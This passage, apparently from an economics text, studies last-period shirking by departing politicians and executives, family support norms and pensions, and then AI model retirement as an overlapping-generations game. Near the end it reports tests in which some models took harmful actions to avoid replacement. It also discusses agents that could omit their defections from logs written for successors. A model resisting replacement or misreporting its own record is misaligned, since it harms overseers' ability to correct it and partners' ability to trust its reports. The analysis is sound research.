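The colleagues in the comparison had served for less time and may still have been learning the job, which would exaggerate the decline. When Fouirnaies and Hall compared legislators with equal experience, the estimated decline was somewhat smaller but didn't disappear. Committee duties are a poorer measure of effort than attendance, because party leaders may prefer to give the posts to members who face another election.

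Schönenberger (2024), in *Out of Office, Out of Step?*, studied the two months between a congressional election and the arrival of the new members, when members who have lost their seats vote on the same bills as those who kept them. Schönenberger compared narrow losers with narrow winners from the same party, since chance largely decides very close races. The losers missed 4.5 percentage points more votes. Their votes also became more extreme by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

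The second result contradicts Lott's finding about how departing members vote. It applies to members who had just fought a close race, who had the most reason to have moderated their votes earlier. Fouirnaies and Hall found no such shift in state legislatures, where voters pay less attention. All three studies found that attendance falls, so the evidence that politicians work less before leaving office is stronger than the evidence that they change how they vote.

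### Governors and mayors who cannot run again

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, studied US governors from 1950 to 1986. Taxes and spending were higher when a term limit prevented a Democratic governor from running again. This difference gradually disappeared in later decades. Higher taxes also aren't necessarily a sign of shirking.

Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, suggest why a last-term effect might be hard to see. A governor in a second and final term has less reason to work hard, but has also won re-election and gained experience. If the two effects are about equal, that governor will look much like a first-term governor who can run again.

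Alt and his co-authors separated the effects by comparing governors in the same term of office, some of whom could run again. Economic growth was higher, and taxes and spending were lower, under governors who could run again. Governors in later terms also did better than those in their first, by a similar amount. The comparison relies on states that moved from a one-term to a two-term limit, so it would overstate the last-term effect if the chance to serve longer attracted better candidates.

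The clearest evidence about elected executives comes from Brazil, where mayors can serve two consecutive terms. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how towns chosen by public lottery had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, found that mayors who could seek re-election misappropriated 27 per cent less than those who couldn't. In the working paper, second-term mayors misused about 7.4 per cent of the money and first-term mayors about 5.4 per cent.

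Second-term mayors might steal more because they are more skilful politicians or because they have had longer to learn how. Ferraz and Finan checked both possibilities. The gap was between 2.9 and 3.7 percentage points when they used close elections to compare similar towns, and 3.9 points when they compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who had held the office before. Neither check is perfect. In the close-election comparison, for example, a mayor who barely wins a second term has still survived one more election than a mayor who barely wins a first.

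### Chief executives near departure

In a company, the equivalent of shirking is cutting spending that will pay off only under the next chief executive. In *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, Dechow and Sloan (1991) found that chief executives of firms with substantial research budgets spent less on research and development in their final years.

Later researchers disputed this. Murphy and Zimmerman suggested in 1993 that poor performance explained the cuts, since a firm in trouble may both reduce its research budget and replace its chief executive. In *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* (1992), Gibbons and Murphy expected investment to fall towards the end of a chief executive's tenure, but found that spending on research and on advertising tended to be highest in the final years.

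Fixed-term contracts match the theory more closely because the end date is known from the start. According to the magazine strategy+business, a study of such contracts found that investment fell by 8 per cent in the second-to-last year and by another 9 per cent in the last, about 16 per cent in total. The study controlled for the executive's age and the firm's size, risk and investment opportunities. But boards choose the length of a contract, and they may set it to end when an investment programme does.

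The evidence on executives is therefore much more mixed than the evidence on politicians. One reason may be that firms anticipate the problem.

### Rewards that arrive after the last period

Models of continuing organizations predict that people who leave will shirk less if someone who stays can still reward or punish them. Several of these studies tested for this effect.

- In *Attendance Rates, Political Shirking, and the Effect of Post-Elective Office Employment* (1990), Lott found that shirking by retiring members of Congress disappeared completely only when both the member and the member's children went on working in government or lobbying.
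- In an earlier version of their paper, Fouirnaies and Hall (2018) report that effort fell most among legislators who never sought office again. The decline was also larger where the limit lasted for life than where legislators only had to sit out a term.
- Ferraz and Finan found that second-term mayors who later ran for higher office were 4.9 percentage points less corrupt than other second-term mayors.

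All three results fit the prediction, but people who plan another career in politics may differ from those who don't. The result for mayors has two further problems. A bad audit might have discouraged the most corrupt from running for higher office, and only about 9 per cent of all mayors ran, so the estimate is based on few cases.

Courts can also punish people after they leave office. In Brazilian towns with a public prosecutor, first-term and second-term mayors differed little. Local media had a similar effect. The gap was 1.4 points in towns with a radio station or newspaper, and almost 10 points in towns with neither.

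It is less clear that parties restrain their departing members. In the working-paper version of their study, Besley and Case note that the Democratic party appeared to lose votes after a governor's final term. The party therefore had a reason to control its governors, but evidently did not fully control them. Schönenberger found that defeated members of Congress remained as loyal to their party's leaders as before. They may have hoped for a job from the party, or may only have still shared its views.

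Firms have more direct ways to protect research spending. *R&D Investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* points out that this spending is public, so a board can see a cut and respond. It cites Cheng's 2004 finding that pay committees adjust contracts to deter cuts as a chief executive approaches retirement. Dechow and Sloan found that the cuts were smaller when chief executives owned more of the company's shares. Shares work like the law that the old sell to the young in Kotlikoff and colleagues' model.

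### Does a rule govern support within families?

A family constitution is an unwritten rule about how much middle-aged people must give their young children and elderly parents. People don't have to support a parent who broke the rule, as with Hammond's rule for pensions. In *Is There Such a Thing as a Family Constitution?*, Cigno, Giannelli and colleagues (2006) tested this idea against altruism, in which people give because they care about the receiver, and exchange, in which they pay relatives for services such as visits and care.

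Under all three explanations, richer people should give more money, so Cigno and his co-authors tried to tell the explanations apart by looking at people whom banks had refused to lend to. A refusal makes people poorer over their lives, so they should give less if they give out of altruism or in exchange for services, but they might give more if they could follow a family constitution.

Suppose a person has 3 units of goods now and 4 later, with logarithmic utility, as in the pension example. Without a family rule, the person could borrow 0.5 at no interest. Under the rule, the person must give 0.5 to the children and 0.25 to the parents now, and receives 1.4 from the children later.

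| Choice | Consumption | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow and ignore the rule | 3.5, then 3.5 | 2.51 |
| Follow the rule without borrowing | 2.25, then 5.4 | 2.50 |
| Neither | 3, then 4 | 2.48 |

The person prefers to borrow and give nothing. If the bank refuses to lend, following the rule becomes the best choice, so the person starts to give.

In this argument, people either borrow or follow the rule. Someone who did both would consume 2.75 and then 4.9, which is worth 2.60, and would therefore follow the rule whether or not the bank refused further credit. Cigno and colleagues reply that banks don't accept a claim on one's children as collateral. But the person in the example can borrow against later income, so the prediction holds only if something else stops people from doing both.

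The data come from a 1991 Bank of Italy survey that covered 6,744 households with children. About 17 per cent had given a substantial sum to friends or relatives living elsewhere. The share was 25 per cent among households that a lender had refused or that hadn't applied because they expected a refusal. Lack of credit raised the chance of giving by an estimated 8.1 percentage points if the head of the household still worked, after adjusting for income, assets and family size.

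The model predicts no such effect for retired people, who have already made their contributions. Cigno and colleagues report that the effect was not significant for them, but the estimate was 7.6 points, almost the same as for workers. Only about 2 per cent of the retired households, around forty, lacked credit, so the survey can't show that the two groups behaved differently.

Causation could also run the other way, because supporting a relative may strain a household's finances and lead a bank to refuse it credit. The researchers therefore used home ownership and region to predict which households would lack credit, and the effect remained for working households. This method fails if region affects giving directly, for instance because family ties are stronger in southern Italy, where credit is also harder to get. Cigno and colleagues answer that many southerners had moved north and would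 have brought their culture with them.

In the theory, the rule is self-enforcing because children refuse to help a parent who neglected a grandparent. Even a perfect estimate would not test this central part of the theory, because the survey did not record who received the money or whether anyone refused to help for this reason.

### When the state changes the pension

Pensions offer another way to test whether family support comes from altruism or from a family constitution. If a government introduces a compulsory pension that returns exactly what people pay in, nobody's lifetime wealth changes, so altruists should give as before. Under a family constitution, however, the pension makes people need their children less in old age, so some will stop following the rule.

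Cigno, Casolaro and Rosati (2000), in *The Role of Social Security in Household Decisions*, found that wider pension coverage in Germany was associated with more saving and fewer births. They suggest that pension contributions replaced transfers within families. But the data are national figures over time, so it is hard to separate the effect of pensions from the effects of everything else that changed in the same decades.

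Billari and Galasso (2021) explain that children used to insure their parents against poverty in old age, but many economists now think people in rich countries have children only because they enjoy having them. Italy's pension reforms of the 1990s made it possible to compare these motives because they treated similar workers differently. They reduced the future pensions of workers with short contribution records and largely protected workers with long ones.

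Workers who expect a smaller pension should have fewer children if they have them for enjoyment, because they are poorer, but more if they want support in old age. Billari and Galasso found that the workers who lost pension wealth had more children after the reforms, which is consistent with wanting support in old age. The main weakness of this evidence is that workers with short records also tend to be younger or to have started work later, which affects when they have children.

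The reform is stronger evidence that some parents expect support from their children than that a rule enforces this support. Parents who instead counted on their children's affection would respond to a smaller pension in the same way.

### Norms that last and norms that change

In *Long-Term Persistence*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2016) found that northern Italian towns that governed themselves in the Middle Ages still have more civic cooperation than their neighbours. Their measures include the number of non-profit associations and how rarely pupils cheat in national tests.

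Towns that became independent may have had lasting advantages, such as a good location. The south provides a test of this, because a strong Norman kingdom kept towns there from governing themselves. Southern towns with the features that had favoured independence in the north, such as a bishop in the year 1000, have no similar advantage today, so the features themselves are unlikely to explain the difference.

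This evidence doesn't show that expectations alone sustained cooperation over the centuries, as they do in Acemoglu and Jackson's model. Self-government may also have left behind wealth or better local institutions, which would give each generation its own reasons to cooperate.

Bau (2021), in *Can Policy Change Culture?*, found that norms can weaken when people need them less. Some ethnic groups in Indonesia and Ghana have customs about whether sons or daughters live with their parents after marriage and support them in old age. New pension programmes made people less likely to follow these customs. Parents also invested less in educating the children who would traditionally have stayed.

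Bau compared how behaviour changed in groups with and without the customs, so permanent differences between the groups can't explain the result. Some other change that affected only the groups with the customs could still explain it. The fall in education is the opposite of what Rangel's model predicts for a pension that people can withhold, but it fits his warning about compulsory ones.

The pension programmes permanently changed incentives, so the reversal does not test Tirole's claim that a short campaign may fail to end a bad norm.

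## AI agents that are replaced by newer versions

AI companies replace their models much faster than voters replace legislators. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, and an AI agent uses such a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. When a newer model takes over an agent's work, it resembles a new player taking a position in an overlapping-generations game. How close the resemblance is depends on what the old model had to lose and what the new model can learn about the old one.

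### How long a model stays in service

Software developers use models through an application programming interface (API). Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the dates when the company removes Claude models from its API, and OpenAI publishes a similar list for its GPT models.

| Model | Date of version | Notice given | API shutdown date | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
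| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |

A company can retire a model from one product and keep it in another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced the model on 23 April, and developers could use it through the API a day later. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that subscribers to those products would lose it on 14 October, less than six months after its release, but API users would keep it. This seems to have happened. At the end of October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* described GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 but not GPT-5.5, and in November the main GPT-5.5 model was still not on the list of API shutdowns.

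A model can remain available through an API long after it leaves a chat product. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Its remaining versions leave the API eleven months later.

New versions also arrive faster than old ones leave, whereas in the standard theory one player leaves whenever another enters. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*. Anthropic listed eight Claude versions as active early in 2026 and fifteen by November.

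### What developers promise retired models

Anthropic retires models because the cost of offering them grows roughly in proportion to their number. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so Anthropic could use them to bring a retired model back.

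Anthropic also promised to interview models about their development and use and to record any preferences they express about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement, but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

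Anthropic did more for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model and developers can request access. Opus 3 had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter with weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

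Anthropic promises to preserve a model's weights whatever the model has done, so this gives a model no extra reason to behave well. In this respect the promise is more like Rangel's compulsory pension than a retirement gift that depends on good conduct.

Opus 3's treatment depended partly on its conduct, since Anthropic chose it for its honesty and its popularity with users, among other traits. But Anthropic made that decision afterward, and a reward can work as a terminal bonus only if the model can expect it while still in service. Students in Helland and colleagues' experiment responded strongly to such a prize, but that doesn't show whether an AI model would.

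### Games between language models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments against standard strategies such as tit-for-tat. Players didn't know when a match would end. The researchers set the chance that it would stop after each round at 10, 25 or 75 per cent.

With the running example's payoffs, the threshold is one half, so two selfish players could sustain cooperation when the chance of the match ending after each round is 10 or 25 per cent, but not when it is 75 per cent. OpenAI's models nevertheless remained highly cooperative in hostile conditions, and did badly as a result. Google's exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while Anthropic's was the most willing to resume cooperation after a breakdown. The models' written explanations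 often referred to how long the match might last. Different developers' models behaved differently at the same expected match length, so that length alone does not predict what an agent will do.

In these tournaments, strategies that scored well became more common in later phases, which is a form of succession. But the two players in a match started and finished together, so no newcomer could reward or punish either of them.

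*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) came closer to overlapping generations. Twelve agents played a donor game, in which one player gives up resources and another receives twice that amount. Donors could see how the recipient had recently behaved towards others. After each generation, the half with the most resources stayed, and newcomers who had seen the survivors' strategies replaced the rest.

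Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had higher average scores than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which scored higher than groups of GPT-4o agents. When agents could pay to punish others, only the Claude groups used this to raise their scores further. Results varied between runs with the same model. This could happen if several norms were possible and early choices determined which one a group adopted.

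Old and new players did overlap in this experiment, but players left for scoring badly rather than for reaching a certain age, so a successful agent could stay from one generation to the next. The newcomers also inherited strategies, whereas Carla needs a record of what Ben did, because an agent told to reward generous people can't do so without knowing who has been generous.

A closer test would resemble Xu and Potters's experiment with people. It would give agents fixed retirement dates and compare staggered with simultaneous replacement, with and without access to earlier records. Researchers would have to work quickly, because models can be retired soon after a study. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 28 October 2025, less than a year after Vallinder and Hughes reported their results, and acknowledges that retirements take away models researchers need for comparative studies.

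### Whose stakes end at retirement

Ben has nothing to gain or lose after his last period. It is harder to say what an AI agent has at stake, or even what counts as the player. Retirement schedules don't answer these questions, so applying the theory to AI agents requires inference. At least four things could count as the player.

| Possible player | When its stakes end | Closest case in the theory |
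|---|---|---|
| One run of a model on a task | When the task ends | Players who start and finish together |
| A model version | When the developer retires it | Ben and Carla |
| A lasting agent whose model changes | When its user closes it | A dynasty |
| The company that uses the agent | At no known date | A permanent player |

One model version can work on many tasks at once. If its training taught it only to do well on the current task, its stakes end with each task, perhaps after a few hours. Retirement then doesn't change its incentives, because every task already has a last period.

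Some agents outlast a single task. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which initially ran on GPT-6 Astra. They keep working between conversations and have their own cloud computers. If OpenAI moves them to a newer model, a user's dot may keep its goals and unfinished work, so the change would be more like a new generation taking over a family business than a stranger joining a team.

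An agent may also pursue the interests of the company that uses it. The company is then the player, and replacing the model is like sending a different negotiator. Two companies that expect to keep dealing with each other face the same threshold of one half as any permanent pair of players.

Retirement therefore matters most for a model version with its own goals, and only if those goals depend on what happens before retirement and not after.

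### What advance notice does

Even for such a model, the problem depends on when it learns its retirement date. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models but may give only about two weeks for previews.

Suppose two agents run on the same model and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once a day. They care only about their payoffs before the model is retired, and they don't discount later ones. Once they learn the retirement date, backward induction implies that they defect every day until then. Before they learn it, there is no known last day from which to start the backward induction.

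They can agree to cooperate until the notice arrives and to defect permanently if either defects earlier. Defecting early gains 2 immediately and loses 2 on each later day before the notice. If the chance of receiving notice on any given day is h, the expected number of those days is (1 − h)/h. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

(1 − h)/h ≥ 1, that is, if h ≤ 1/2.

For models that last a year or more, the daily chance of replacement is far lower than this, so the agents can cooperate until they receive notice. Cooperation then breaks down until they are replaced, so the breakdown lasts longer when the notice is longer.

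| Lifetime and notice taken from | Days of notice | Share of lifetime | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61 | 14% | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 37% | 2.25 |

A long notice period gives customers the time they need to test a replacement, but in this example it makes cooperation harder. The developer could avoid most of the loss by replacing the two agents at different times. As in the twenty-period example, the agents could then cooperate until the older one's last day, provided the newcomer could see what had happened.

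The example assumes that the notice reaches the agents. Developers email it to customers and publish it online long after they have trained the model, so an agent would learn the date only if somebody told it or it looked the date up. It might guess from earlier models that it has a year or so, but it would not know exactly which day is its last.

Anthropic also publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each active model. For Claude Opus 4.6, this is 5 February 2027. Backward induction can't start from this date because it requires a known final period, and the model may stay in service longer.

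### Versions in service together

Having fifteen Claude versions in service at once does not guarantee much overlap, because two models can be available at the same time without ever working together.

Agents that work together may be replaced at the same time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro can assign parts of a task to several agents in parallel. If they all run on the same model, changing that model replaces the whole team, which removes the incentive that kept the team of four in the earlier example working.

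Whether replacement is staggered can depend on where customers use the models. On 1 September 2026, GitHub removed six models at once from most parts of Copilot, its programming assistant (GitHub, 2026). The six included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Copilot kept Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5.

A Copilot user who paired Gemini 3.1 Pro with Opus 4.6 would have lost both on the same day. A user who paired Opus 4.6 with Opus 5 would have lost only Opus 4.6, and a developer using Anthropic's API could have kept both Opus models.

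Customers could therefore create staggered teams by upgrading one agent at a time, but they would have to keep using some older models, which may be less capable. Xu and Potters found only weak evidence that staggering makes people cooperate more, so the benefit for AI agents is uncertain too.

Older versions can also come back. When subscribers to one ChatGPT plan reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT switches them to GPT-5.6. An agent that may return has more to lose from a bad record than one that leaves permanently.

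### What a successor can read

A new AI agent may be able to learn more about the past than a human newcomer can, because software can keep a complete log of what the previous agent did. Unlike Carla, the new agent could read the log and wouldn't have to rely on what a departing player chose to say.

OpenAI stores conversations and memories in the user's account, so they can outlast any particular model. But temporary chats create no new memories, and a user can restrict a project's memory to that project. A new model may therefore have less information about past interactions than its predecessor had.

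In the smallest Prisoner's Dilemma, even a patchy record can be enough to sustain cooperation. If Ben defects, Carla discovers it with probability r and otherwise assumes that he cooperated. Without discounting, Ben gets 5 by cooperating and 1 + r + 5(1 − r) by defecting, so he cooperates if r is at least 1/4.

Who controls the record matters more. An agent that writes its own summary for its successor could leave out its defections, as Ann might when she briefs Carla. Agents that can edit their logs are closer to the long-lived players in Pei's model, who almost never cooperate. A log that the agent can't alter avoids this problem.

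A partner also has to know which model it is dealing with. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models automatically from 1 December 2026. Programs would keep using the old names but get different answers.

A partner who didn't notice that an agent had been replaced would treat the new model according to the old one's record. This could help sustain cooperation, because the new model would be punished for the old one's offenses, as successors are in a dynasty. But it would also mislead the partner about how the new model behaves. Customers who know only a firm's brand have a similar problem in Tirole's model.

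### Concern for the next version

A player with dynastic preferences gives up some of its own payoff for its successors. Such preferences could make up for a model's lack of a stake in the future, but there is little evidence that models have them. In its retirement interview, Opus 3 expressed the hope that developers would use what they had learned from it to build better AI systems. Anthropic cautions that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers, and Opus 3 gave up none of its own payoff by expressing this hope.

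Developers cannot assume that models will be indifferent to being replaced. In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic found that some models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way to prevent it.

It is also unclear which successor a model would care about. Each member of a dynasty has one successor with the same preferences. Anthropic recommended Claude Opus 4.6 as the replacement for Claude Sonnet 3.7 when that model retired in February 2026, but by November it recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. Customers can also switch to another developer, whose model may have been trained quite differently.

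An agent that cared about its user would avoid this difficulty, because the user stays the same whichever model comes next. If it valued the user's results equally before and after its retirement, approaching retirement would give it no new reason to defect, even if a competitor's model replaced it.
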